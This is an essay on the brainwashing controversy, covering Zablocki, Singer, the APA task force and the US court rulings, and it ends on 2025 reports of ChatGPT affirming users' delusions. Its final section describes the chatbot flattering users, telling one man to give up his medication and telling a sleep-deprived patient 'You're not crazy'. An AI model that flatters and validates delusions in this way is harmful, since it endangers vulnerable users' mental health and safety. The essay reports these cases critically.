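In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) and later papers, Zablocki argued that brainwashing plays no part in recruitment, so both sides had been arguing about the wrong stage. In his theory, groups with a charismatic leader gain members in ordinary ways, by being attractive and easy to enter, and many members soon leave. The group may then brainwash a few of those who remain. If he is right, Barker's 90% who never joined are irrelevant, and the people to study are the 40 or 50 who were still there after two years.

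Zablocki (2005) sets out the theory as eight definitions and twelve hypotheses. Brainwashing aims to produce a "deployable agent", a member who goes on obeying when nobody is watching. The group first strips away the person's old convictions and relationships, then gets him to look to the group for beliefs and comfort. Finally, it takes him through a symbolic death and rebirth, after which he regards the new convictions as his own. Throughout, the group alternates harshness with affection and demands repeated confessions. Zablocki took much of this from Lifton, but he had also seen something like it while studying the Bruderhof, a religious commune.

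The result is a rise in what Zablocki calls exit costs, meaning what a person believes they would lose by leaving. He measures them by the size of the bribe it would take to get the person to leave. If a member says this year that she would leave for $10,000 and next year that it would take $100,000, her exit costs have gone up. In practice the costs are mostly emotional. A member who panics at the thought of losing the group has high exit costs even if she is free to go, and he thinks such a person will do almost anything to stay in favour, including, in some cases, die.

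He proposed several tests. The simplest is to check whether a person's exit costs are higher after the process than before it. Another is to check whether obedience lasts. If members obey only while the pressure is on, the theory is wrong about that group. He also expected a group to use fewer resources watching its members after brainwashing them, and to save more resources this way than the process had used. The last test distinguishes blind obedience from sincere agreement when a group's doctrine is changing. Followers who think for themselves will sometimes change their minds before the leader does, while those who merely obey will always change after the leader, and quickly.

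These are real predictions, and some look practical to test. But the bribe test has problems. Suppose half the members of a group would leave for $1,000 and the other half for $100,000, and the first half leave over the year. A researcher who surveys the group before and after will find that the average bribe needed has almost doubled, although nobody has changed. Zablocki avoids this by insisting on measuring individuals, but then the researcher has to choose them before anyone knows who will stay, and keep track of those who leave.

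Exit costs also rise for ordinary reasons. Most people would want more money to leave a spouse after ten years than after ten weeks. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) reports that people born into new religions found it much harder to leave than those who had joined, partly because leaving meant breaking with their parents. Leaving was painful for them even though nobody had stripped them of an earlier identity. A rise in exit costs would therefore support Zablocki's theory only if it exceeded the rise among comparable members who had not been through his three stages. Zablocki calls such controls straightforward, but in 2019 Kent and Lindquist were still urging researchers to design tests of whether brainwashing could be measured reliably.

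### Anthony's objection about free will

The psychologist Dick Anthony replied to Zablocki in a chapter of a 2001 book that Zablocki had co-edited. Anthony argued that all brainwashing theorists claim to separate voluntary from involuntary conduct, and that no observation can do this. A member who stays for thirty years may be trapped or happy, and if he says he is happy, the theorist can reply that a brainwashed person would say so too. Anthony also accused Zablocki of "tactical ambiguity", meaning that Zablocki denied any interest in free will while using language that implied its loss.

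Zablocki compared members of cults with battered wives, whose "capacity to make independent decisions about leaving" can wear down. He called exit costs a barrier to free religious choice. In his 1971 book on the Bruderhof, he described thought reform as an involuntary method of changing someone's world view.

Zablocki answered by breaking the chapter into 98 numbered propositions and judging whether each one disputed his theory, was relevant to it and was correct. He found none that met all three criteria. He was hardly a neutral judge of his own critic, and his tone doesn't help (he compares the search for a good point to a boy digging through manure in the hope of finding a pony). But his main answer is reasonable. He agreed that nobody can test for the loss of free will and said his theory did not mention it. Sociologists assume that society can make some choices very difficult without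 making them impossible, as when some battered wives do leave. As for the 1971 passage, he said he had meant that the Chinese took their prisoners to the place of persuasion by force, whereas people came to the Bruderhof voluntarily.

Anthony also proposed a test. If brainwashing traps people, groups that practise it should lose fewer members than other groups, and researchers should be able to find current members who want to leave but can't. Zablocki admitted that there was no evidence of lower turnover, but said that turnover was the wrong measure because a group can lose most of its recruits and still keep a devoted core. This is true, and Barker's figures would fit it, but it also stops the data that are easiest to collect from counting against the theory. Zablocki had less to say about the second half of the test, which seems more promising because the theory directly predicts that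 some members will want to leave but stay.

Both men had prior ties to the subject. Anthony was a devotee of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba and had dropped out of graduate school soon after first encountering him. When he later heard a lawyer cite a medical student's similar decision as proof that a cult had brainwashed the student, he recognised his own history. Zablocki had spent decades defending a version of the brainwashing idea. This background partly explains why their dispute was heated, but their arguments have to be judged separately.

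Zablocki seems to have the better argument on free will. His written theory can do without the concept, even if his more colourful phrases rely on it. The problem is that the remaining theory treats coercive persuasion as an unusually strong combination of familiar pressures, such as isolation, confession and the fear of losing one's friends, rather than as a separate mechanism. Zablocki is the most careful defender of the concept of brainwashing, yet in one of his replies he says of it, "It's just an extreme form of ordinary persuasion." In another he says that only someone who has already decided that one is bad and the other good needs to tell brainwashing apart from religious conversion.

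### Looking for the programme and looking for the condition

Kent and Lindquist found that "brainwashing" can refer to a programme or to a mental condition, and part of the quarrel came from this double meaning. Barker tested for the condition, or at least for its most visible sign, and seldom found it. Zablocki defined brainwashing by what a group attempts, "whether or not" the attempt succeeds. Barker and Zablocki would therefore both be right about a group that ran a brainwashing programme for years without producing the condition in anyone.

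The programme is by far the easier of the two to establish. The sociologist Stephen Kent has argued that the Church of Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force was a brainwashing programme for existing members. His criteria include forcible confinement, physical maltreatment, forced confessions and intense study of doctrine. A researcher can look for evidence of each without measuring anyone's capacity to choose. Lorne Dawson, also a sociologist, objected that Kent relied too much on embittered former members. Kent replied that he had also used court records and the organisation's own documents, and that none of his interviewees had been through deprogramming.

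Psychiatry has not supplied a marker for brainwashing. The American diagnostic manual mentions it in an entry on people whose sense of identity has changed, or who have begun to question it, after "prolonged and intense coercive persuasion". The entry groups recruitment by sects with torture and long imprisonment. It describes a possible outcome but not how a clinician could tell that coercive persuasion caused it rather than something more ordinary, such as a divorce. *The Brainwashing Myth*, an essay by a religious-studies scholar, observes that when an army trains people to kill, we call it basic training rather than brainwashing.

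Barker did not think that social influence was always weak. Years after her study of the Unification Church, she interviewed a convicted terrorist who had been groomed to be a suicide bomber, and concluded that social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". Kent and Lindquist take this as a concession that brainwashing exists. Barker may have been conceding less than that, since she had always held that the company people keep constrains them to varying degrees, and this woman was an extreme case. Cases like hers, and Jonestown, are good reason to believe that social influence can occasionally do terrible things to people, but they don't show where persuasion becomes coercion. Sociologists could leave that question open, but American courts needed an answer to decide whether a church owed its former members damages.

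## Margaret Singer's expert testimony and its exclusion from court

The best-known American trial about brainwashing was that of Patricia Hearst, a newspaper heiress. The Symbionese Liberation Army, a small Californian terrorist group, kidnapped her in 1974, and two months later she helped it rob a bank. Lifton and other psychiatrists testified for her defence in 1976, but the jury convicted her. According to *United States v. Hearst* (N.D. Cal. 1976), her lawyers also asked at least three times to call Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had studied returned prisoners of war with Schein, but the judge refused. Singer wanted to compare the style of Hearst's own words with that of the messages she had recorded for her captors, to show that someone else had composed the messages.

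In the civil suits of the 1980s, Singer claimed that religious and self-improvement groups could destroy a person's capacity to choose without any physical force. This was a much more ambitious claim than the one about Hearst, whose captors had guns, and judges had to decide whether it was science.

### What Singer's theory claimed

In a 1983 declaration for two former members of the Unification Church, Singer wrote that its recruiters systematically manipulated the social influences around a newcomer until he "loses the capacity to exercise his own free will and judgment". The American Psychological Association (APA) quoted this description in a brief opposing her, and complained that she had only hinted at how the manipulation worked. She had mentioned methods such as flattery and affection, constant company, lectures, prayer, singing, hiking and discussions that made recruits feel guilty.

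Her academic writing is more specific. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, which she wrote with the sociologist Richard Ofshe, describes groups whose members accept the group's view of the world, watch one another and report back, and are kept in line by psychological, social and material sanctions. Together these conditions can produce a "highly deployable agent", an idea Zablocki also used. For example, a member might tell her room-mate that she doubts the leader's latest prophecy. The room-mate reports her, her friends turn cold, and someone warns her that people who leave go mad. When she takes back what she said, everyone is kind again. After a few rounds of this she may stop voicing doubts and eventually stop having them.

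All of this is plausible, and most people have seen milder versions of it in a school or an office. It is harder to conclude from strong pressure that the member could no longer decide for herself.

Singer and Ofshe also had to explain how such groups could convert people without guards, when Chinese prisons had converted so few with them. They argued that the Chinese had mostly attacked political opinions, which are peripheral to a person's sense of self, while the newer groups attacked central parts of it, such as confidence in one's own sanity. *Thought Reform Programs and the Production of Psychiatric Casualties* adds that even in China, success "did not depend on prison settings, physical abuse, or death threats". That may be true of the revolutionary colleges, but they operated under a dictatorship, so their success is weak evidence of what a group could do in a weekend in California.

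The theory rested largely on interviews. The Los Angeles Times' *High Court to Hear Appeal of Suit Accusing Moon's Church of Fraud* reports that Singer had talked to about 260 people who had been connected with the Unification Church. Such interviews can't show how many other people encountered the same methods and went home without joining, as nine in ten of Barker's workshop guests did.

Singer sometimes made a much weaker claim about brainwashing. In *The process of brainwashing*, she writes that ordinary people correctly understand it as exploitative manipulation, and that they usually describe someone who has "conned" others into going along with a plan. But the victim of a con still makes a choice, although on false information, and the law has long had a remedy for such deception.

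Some juries sided with the people she testified for. One was Robert Kropinski, who had spent eleven years in Transcendental Meditation. He said the movement had harmed him psychologically and falsely promised that he would learn to fly. In January 1987 a federal jury found two of its organisations liable for fraud and negligence and awarded him $137,890, according to The Washington Post's *Man Who Said He Didn't Get To Fly Awarded $138,000* (1987). He had asked for $9 million. The verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought of coercive persuasion, since they could have found fraud based only on the promise that he would fly.

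### The task force and the APA's change of course

Psychologists were already testifying in such cases when the APA began to consider the subject. *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* (Amitrani and Di Marzio, 2000) quotes an internal proposal from July 1983, according to which nobody had examined "coercive persuasion" as closely as other psychological techniques. The proposal named the Unification Church and Scientology among the groups using it. The APA's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology set up a Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Methods of Persuasion and Control (DIMPAC) and made Singer its chair. Her five colleagues included Louis West, who had testified for Hearst, and Michael Langone of the American Family Foundation, which campaigned against cults.

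In their draft *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) put the number of cultic groups in the United States at about 3,000. They thought that at least ten million Americans had passed through one in the previous fifteen years, and that manipulative techniques had seriously harmed thousands of people and families. The draft is available on the website of CESNUR, an Italian centre that defends new religions.

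They also admitted that no reliable data existed for comparing how often people came to harm in religious cults and in mainstream society. They described a sensible way to get better evidence, which was to pick ten to fifteen groups at random from existing lists and study each one in depth. But this would be costly, so they relied on anecdotes and on groups that had already attracted researchers' attention. Their definition was also a problem, because it counted a group as a cult only if it used unethical manipulation to the actual or possible detriment of its members or others. This makes "cults are harmful" almost true by definition, so the claim that needs evidence is that a particular group is a cult.

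When the board met that autumn, most members thought the task force had written "a good report", according to *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* (Thomas, 1986), a staff member's note to the task force. Because the issues were so important, the board decided to send the report to outside reviewers and discuss it again in May.

On 5 February 1987 the APA's directors voted to join a brief in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association*, a case before the California Supreme Court in which Singer was an expert for the plaintiffs. The APA filed it five days later with more than twenty scholars, including Barker, Melton and Richardson. They argued that Singer's theory was "not a meaningful scientific concept" and that the lower courts had rightly excluded it. They also objected to her methods, saying that nobody could check her data, that her informants were not impartial, and that she had not shown that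 the church caused the problems she found in former members.

The APA had therefore told a court that the theory was unscientific while its own task force was still studying it. After members protested, the APA withdrew from the brief in late March, though the individual scholars stayed on. The APA told the court that it did not mean to endorse any opposing view and might later agree with the brief (American Psychological Association, 1987). In a 1989 memorandum, it explained that its directors had thought it premature to take a position before the task force finished.

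The board then rejected the task force's report on 11 May. In its memorandum, the American Psychological Association's *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987), the board told the task force's members that their work "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". It asked them not to circulate the report without saying that the board had found it unacceptable. The board also said it did not believe "we have sufficient information available to guide us in taking a position".

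Two outside reviews came with the memorandum. Jeffrey Fisher, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, thought no good data existed in this area. He said the task force had drawn strong conclusions from flawed studies and from press stories about people who were probably not typical. He found no data to support its statement that a significant percentage of cult members suffered clear harm. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa had no sympathy for Moon or Scientology, but wrote that psychologists "just don't know" much about techniques of persuasion and should admit it. He also thought the word "brainwashing" explained nothing.

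### How both sides overstated the memorandum

Defenders of new religions soon treated the APA's rejection of the report as a refutation of Singer's theory. In a motion filed in *Armstrongs Request for Judicial Notice* (1995), the Church of Scientology International told a federal court in Los Angeles that the APA had rejected Singer's thesis "because it lacks scientific basis". Amitrani and Di Marzio quote Massimo Introvigne, CESNUR's director, telling Italian radio listeners in 1997 that the APA had declared that brainwashing does not exist. They also report Langone's recollection that someone at a deposition once handed him a copy of the memorandum with the last paragraph missing.

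The board's memorandum counts against the task force's evidence but leaves the theory open, just as a medical journal that turns down a badly designed drug trial has not shown that the drug doesn't work. Introvigne argued in *Liar, Liar* that the board left open only the broader question of unethical persuasion in general. This reading seems strained, because the board had set up the task force partly to look at religious groups.

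Singer's supporters exaggerated too. Lawyers in a later case presented the APA's withdrawal from the Molko brief as a repudiation of the brief's criticisms, although the APA had expressly said otherwise. Amitrani and Di Marzio, writing in a journal whose publisher opposes cults, describe the memorandum accurately. They are less convincing on a resolution that the APA's division for the psychology of religion adopted a few years later. The division found "no consensus" that research was sufficient to equate "undue non-physical persuasion" with what religious groups typically do. Amitrani and Di Marzio take this wording as an acknowledgement that such persuasion exists, but the division could use the term without accepting that.

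They also think it looks suspicious that the board changed its mind between November and May. The directors' vote in February may have influenced that change. A simpler explanation is that the board had seen the draft only at the November meeting, and thought less of it after four people had read it carefully.

In court, however, what the memorandum actually said hurt Singer nearly as much as the exaggerated version. The party calling an expert must show that the expert's theory is sound enough for a jury to hear, so "we don't have enough information" counts against that party.

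### The Frye test

In the 1980s most American courts used a test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about an early lie detector, to decide whether to admit new scientific evidence. Under Frye, an expert can draw conclusions from a scientific principle only if the principle has "gained general acceptance" in its field. The judge has to decide only whether the relevant specialists broadly agree that the principle is correct, not whether it is.

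Relying on agreement among experts helps judges, who are rarely scientists, and keeps persuasive experts with fringe views away from juries. But it also excludes ideas that are new and correct, and it gives people with a stake in a lawsuit a reason to influence what professional bodies say, as both sides of the brainwashing dispute tried to do. In *A Confidential Memorandum*, Hadden (1989) wrote to fellow social scientists on behalf of Barker and the sociologist David Bromley about "forensic and related issues" concerning new religions, and reported on meetings with other academics. The memorandum, which is hosted on a website that opposes cults, shows that some of the experts whose agreement courts were trying to measure were also organising, though there is nothing improper in scholars discussing court cases with each other.

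### Molko v. Holy Spirit Association

David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, was waiting for a bus in San Francisco in January 1979 when two strangers recruiting for the Unification Church invited him to dinner. He asked whether they had a "religious connection", and they said no. That night a van took him to the church's camp at Boonville, where days of exercise, lectures and discussion left him no time alone. Somebody walked with him to the bathroom. He asked to go back to San Francisco more than once, but each time the others talked him into staying.

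On the twelfth day a member told him which group it was. He was angry and confused, but he stayed, gave the church $6,000 and became a member. Deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him as he left the California bar examination. Tracy Leal, who was 19, had a similar experience that summer. She asked her hosts directly whether they were Moonies, and they told her the truth 22 days after meeting her.

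Molko and Leal both sued the church for fraud. The church conceded, for the sake of argument, that its members had lied to recruit them. But a fraud victim must have relied on the lie, and Molko and Leal had learned the truth before they formally joined. They had to explain why they hadn't left then, and they argued that coercive persuasion had prevented them. Singer and a psychiatrist, Samuel Benson, examined them both and declared that the church's methods had made them incapable of responding independently when they learned the truth.

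The trial judge excluded these declarations, calling the experts' opinions "veiled value judgments" about the church's whole outlook, and an appeal court agreed. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), six of the seven judges on the Supreme Court of California disagreed. They reasoned that because experts differed over whether brainwashing could work without physical force, a jury should decide whether it had happened to these two people. They revived the claims for fraud, emotional distress and the return of Molko's money.

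This was a victory for the plaintiffs but a smaller one for Singer, because the court never decided whether the theory met the Frye test. The majority wrote that they "need not resolve the controversy" over brainwashing. They thought the plaintiffs' own statements, such as Leal's description of herself as "robot-like", were enough to raise the issue even if the lower courts had been right to exclude the experts. They also declined to consider some of the church's arguments against the experts because the church had raised them too late.

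The majority were less careful about harm. They wrote that many people who go through coercive persuasion develop serious disorders, "up to and including schizophrenia, self-mutilation, and suicide". They cited a law review article and its sources for this, but gave no figures or base rate.

The dissenting judge, Carl Anderson, looked more closely at what Molko had done in the camps. Molko had threatened to hit a member who was following him around, told other members that he doubted Moon was the Messiah, and never mentioned several thousand dollars he still had. This sounds more like a man who kept changing his mind under heavy pressure than one who could no longer decide for himself. But his complaint about the recruiters' lies doesn't depend on any theory of the will. He asked a direct question, got a false answer, and would probably have gone home if he had heard the truth.

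The court rejected Leal's claim for false imprisonment. She agreed that nobody had restrained her or threatened her with violence. She had stayed because she came to believe her family would be damned if she left, and the court held that a church is free to preach damnation. This part of the ruling soon affected an Orange County case, in which the family of a girl named Robin George had won $32.5 million from the Hare Krishna movement, which the trial judge cut to $9.7 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules* reports that the brainwashing claim failed on appeal because, after Molko, the family needed to show that the Krishnas had physically restrained her.

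### Kropinski and Fishman

Kropinski also lost his award. In 1988 a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously held that the trial judge should not have let Singer testify on coercive persuasion. It found that Kropinski had given no evidence that her theory of thought reform without physical threats had "a significant following in the scientific community, let alone general acceptance". The court ruled on an incomplete record, so another plaintiff could have offered more evidence.

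Prosecutors accused Steven Fishman of posing as a shareholder in class actions between 1983 and 1988 to collect settlement money. He pleaded insanity and argued that Scientology's influence had contributed to his state of mind. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described his two experts' planned testimony in *United States v. Fishman* (1990).

Singer would have testified that Fishman was odd and extremely suggestible long before he met Scientologists, that their techniques acted on this condition, and that he then lived in a delusional world for at least five years. This amounts to a claim that the techniques amplified a condition he already had. Ofshe would have said that Scientology regularly leads people to believe they have superhuman powers, that it had worked on Fishman for nearly ten years, and that he was little more than a clerk in the organisation's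 own fraud.

Judge Jensen first compared other specialists' views. Fishman's defence submitted many declarations from reputable psychologists and sociologists who agreed with Singer and Ofshe, and the government submitted an equal number from people who didn't. The defence also cited Singer's entry on cults in the Merck Manual, a standard medical reference. Jensen accepted that the entry showed her standing as a psychologist, but not that it showed her colleagues agreed with her about thought reform.

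Jensen gave more weight to professional bodies. He cited the APA's brief, its rejection of the task force's report and a similar brief from the American Sociological Association. The sociologists' association had also withdrawn after members, including Ofshe, objected. Jensen misdated the APA's rejection of the report to October 1988, seventeen months too late, and didn't mention the board's statement that it lacked the information to take a position. But his main point, that neither association had endorsed the theory, was correct.

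Jensen borrowed an example from one of the briefs to explain why the specialists disagreed. Nearly everyone hands over money to a mugger with a knife, but only some people give to a harmless beggar. Researchers can't observe free will, so they infer coercion from how uniformly people respond to the same pressure. Jensen thought persuasion without force was closer to begging, and that scientists had no agreed way to tell when it removed a person's choice. Few people who attended the Unification Church's workshops went on to join, which is evidence against coercion if uniform responses are the test.

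This argument has a gap, because the beggar test shows whether a pressure would overcome an average person, but Singer said that Fishman was unusually suggestible. A threat that most people would laugh at might terrify someone who already has delusions. Jensen answered that Singer and Ofshe claimed they could tell how much non-physical pressure it takes to overcome a person of a particular character, but that nobody had agreed on how to measure this.

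The judge therefore excluded Ofshe's testimony entirely, partly because a sociologist could not diagnose anyone's state of mind. Singer could still testify about her examination of Fishman and whether he had been mentally ill at the time, but she could not tell the jury that thought reform was the cause. A psychologist who examines a person can often establish that he is deluded, but she learns much less about what caused the delusion.

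Fishman and the government also disagreed about when he joined Scientology. He said 1979, and the government said 1986, after he had committed most of the alleged frauds. If the government was right, Scientology could not have caused most of them, whatever its techniques could do to people in general.

### From Frye to Daubert

The Fishman ruling gave defendants a strong precedent. The following year, Scientology's lawyers argued in their *Motion to Exclude Testimony of Margaret Singer* (1991) that her theory lacked general acceptance and conflicted with religious freedom, that she was biased, and that her evidence would prejudice a jury.

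In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts. It told federal judges to assess for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. They can ask whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers and what standards control its use. General acceptance became one consideration among several. Some states, including California, kept a version of the Frye test for new scientific techniques.

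Singer might have done a little better under the new test, since she had published her work and no longer needed a consensus. But she would have struggled with the question about error rates. Suppose she had interviewed forty people in the third week of a Boonville course, without knowing what they would do next, and identified those who had lost the capacity to leave. If half of that group had gone home within a month, her method would have had a high error rate. Such a study would have been practical, and more useful to a judge than another twenty declarations from either side.

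### The lawsuits against the APA

Singer and Ofshe believed that the two associations and a number of scholars had conspired to destroy their reputations and their work as expert witnesses. They first sued in federal court in New York, under a law meant to fight organised crime, and a judge dismissed the case in 1993. In January 1994 they sued again in California and lost. CESNUR lists the court's order of 17 June 1994 among its *Documents on Brainwashing Controversies and the APA*.

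Neither court ruled on whether coercive persuasion exists. The failed conspiracy suit was not a finding against the scientific theory, and nor was the board's memorandum, though people have cited both that way.

### What courts have admitted since

Prosecutors have since found ways to present psychological pressure to juries without claiming that anyone lost their free will, helped mainly by a change in the law. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), which concerned two men with intellectual disabilities who worked unpaid on a Michigan farm, the Supreme Court held that "involuntary servitude" required physical or legal coercion. The justices worried that a broader definition might cover a religious leader whose followers worked for nothing because of his teaching.

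In 2000 Congress responded with a forced-labour law that also covers threats of serious non-physical harm. As later amended, it counts psychological, financial and reputational harm, and the test is whether the harm was serious enough to make a reasonable person of the same background, in the same circumstances, keep working to avoid it. Jurors can decide this by looking at the threat and the person's situation, without an expert to tell them whether her will had failed.

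Keith Raniere led NXIVM, a self-improvement organisation in New York State. A secret group within it demanded nude photographs and damaging statements from women who joined, and the women had reason to fear that the group would release this "collateral" if they disobeyed. NXIVM had many of the features that Singer described, but at Raniere's trial in 2019 the prosecution could point to blackmail material. The jury convicted him of racketeering, sex trafficking and forced-labour conspiracy, among other crimes.

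Dawn Hughes, a forensic psychologist, testified for the prosecution there and at the trials of the singer R. Kelly in 2021 and the music producer Sean Combs in 2025. Experts like Hughes explain how people commonly respond to abuse, including why many victims stay with a violent partner or take years to tell anyone. Some also describe coercive control, a pattern in which one person dominates another through isolation, surveillance, threats and control of money. These tactics overlap heavily with Singer's list, but the experts describe them for a different purpose. Defence lawyers often argue that a woman who stayed must have consented, and the experts tell the jury that abused people commonly stay.

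Such testimony is easier to support with research than a claim about lost will, because investigators can count how many victims stay or delay reporting. But it proves less, because even if most victims delay reporting, most people who delay reporting may not be victims. An expert who has never met the complainant also can't say whether she is a victim.

Judges still disagree about how much of this expert testimony to allow. At Combs's trial, the judge let Hughes explain why victims stay in abusive relationships but barred her from testifying about coercive control. The jury acquitted Combs of sex trafficking and racketeering and convicted him on two lesser charges.

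## The ChatGPT reports of 2025: case histories, chat logs and self-reports

Critics of Margaret Singer complained that nobody could check her interviews. Many people who say that a chatbot harmed them still have the whole conversation, so researchers can check at least part of the story. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard raised the possibility of such harm in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023, when there were no verified cases. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises his editorial as suggesting that talking to a machine that seems alive might set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially if it confirmed their far-fetched ideas. In Østergaard's invented examples, one patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another believed that he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet.

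He later wrote in *Chatbots and delusions* (2025) that his concern had been "merely based on speculation". By then many users and relatives had written to him. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he is now "quite certain" that the link is causal, but considers his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

Østergaard deserves some credit for warning of these cases before they appeared, but part of his warning was almost bound to come true. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a sceptical commentary, points out that patients have long believed they were receiving personal messages through radio, television and online platforms. Once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, some people with psychosis would have had delusions about chatbots even if the technology were harmless. The patient who fears the intelligence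 agency could have said the same about his radio. Østergaard's bolder prediction was that the chatbot, unlike a radio, would agree with him.

### The April 2025 update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that accidentally made the chatbot more agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the measures it uses to score replies in training. This and other changes weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

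Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

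The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks* says that Østergaard dates a sharp rise in reports to this update. The update can't be the whole explanation, because it was available for less than a week and some of the trouble began earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) says that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe.

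An early press story has the same problem with dates. On 4 May, Rolling Stone reported on an online discussion titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", in an article quoted by Mind Matters. A 27-year-old teacher had started the discussion because her partner thought ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe, and many people replied with similar stories. According to another excerpt, in FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025), he had gone from using ChatGPT to organise his schedule to weeping over messages that called him a "spiral starchild". This took four or five weeks, so it must have begun by early April. The update may have made him worse, but it didn't start the process, and withdrawing it only returned him to the version he had used before.

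### The press cases

Dolan retells a later New York Times report about Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT about the theory that we live in a simulation. The chatbot told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake others, and encouraged him to give up his medication. He spent up to 16 hours a day talking to it before he realised something was wrong.

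By November the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes this count alongside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that serious problems affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Clinicians told the newspaper that Altman's remark might understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. These cases cannot settle how large the risk is, because journalists found them by looking for them.

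The men in the two most extreme cases that Aarhus University describes both had a history of mental illness. One, a 35-year-old whose illness was severe, believed he had met a conscious being called "Juliet" in ChatGPT and that OpenAI had cut him off from her. The other, aged 56, told a chatbot he called "Bobby" that people around him were conspiring against him, and it agreed. Both episodes ended in death. If the chatbots contributed, they probably did so by amplifying an existing illness.

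Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, led a review of the press cases to look for a common path. It circulated in 2025, and The Lancet Psychiatry published it in March 2026. In the proposed path, people first use a chatbot for everyday tasks and learn to trust it. They move on to personal or philosophical questions, and the conversation settles on one theme. The chatbot keeps agreeing, and they drift further from what other people believe until they act on the new belief. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is based on cases that ended badly. Millions of people presumably move from everyday tasks to personal questions and go no further along this path.

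Repetition can also make the evidence look larger than it is. Information for Practice's *‘ChatGPT Psychosis’* (2025) repeats the same 50 cases from the New York Times. A later review, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, takes its recurring themes from the list of cases in Morrin's review.

### The patient who looked for her brother

Journalists rarely have a full medical history. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient they treated at the University of California, San Francisco, for whom they had both the history and the chat logs. Ms A was 26 and worked in medicine. She took venlafaxine for depression and anxiety, and methylphenidate, a stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been psychotic or manic.

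After building up what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she began using GPT-4o. She asked it some mundane questions, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night on this, giving ChatGPT details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy".

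ChatGPT told her that it could never replace her brother and that nobody could download his full consciousness, but it also listed traces of him online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it told her: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors withheld the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and gave her antipsychotic drugs. After seven days she went home, free of delusions.

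Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role". Its encouraging replies did come while the belief was forming. But the logs also show that Ms A brought the idea to ChatGPT, and she had lost a lot of sleep before her first message. Lack of sleep and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis without any chatbot. Although this was her first psychotic episode, amplification of an idea she already had seems a better description than induction.

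Ms A's delusions came back three months later, after she had gone back to ChatGPT, now named "Alfred" after Batman's butler. In drug safety, a rechallenge is when a patient who recovered after stopping a drug takes it again. If the reaction returns and nothing else has changed, the drug is probably responsible. Ms A's relapse resembles a successful rechallenge, except that several other things had changed too.

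| | Before the first episode | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the belief | GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" |
| Sleep | A 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Methylphenidate and venlafaxine | Taking both | Taking both again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Her psychiatrist had stopped it |

Since all the suspected causes returned together, we can't tell from the relapse which of them mattered. If anything, it is slight evidence against the chatbot, because that was the only one that returned in a weaker form. Pierre and colleagues say the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and accept that this supports a more coincidental role. A defender of the causal claim could reply that a belief is easier to revive than to form, so the first conversations might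 still have caused her delusions. A better test would have kept her sleep and medicines constant and changed only the chatbot, but no doctor could ethically arrange one.

Other published cases have similar complications. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken several drugs before he became manic. His chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested over thousands of messages that she had supernatural powers. But she arrived at hospital with a fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, which could point to a physical illness.

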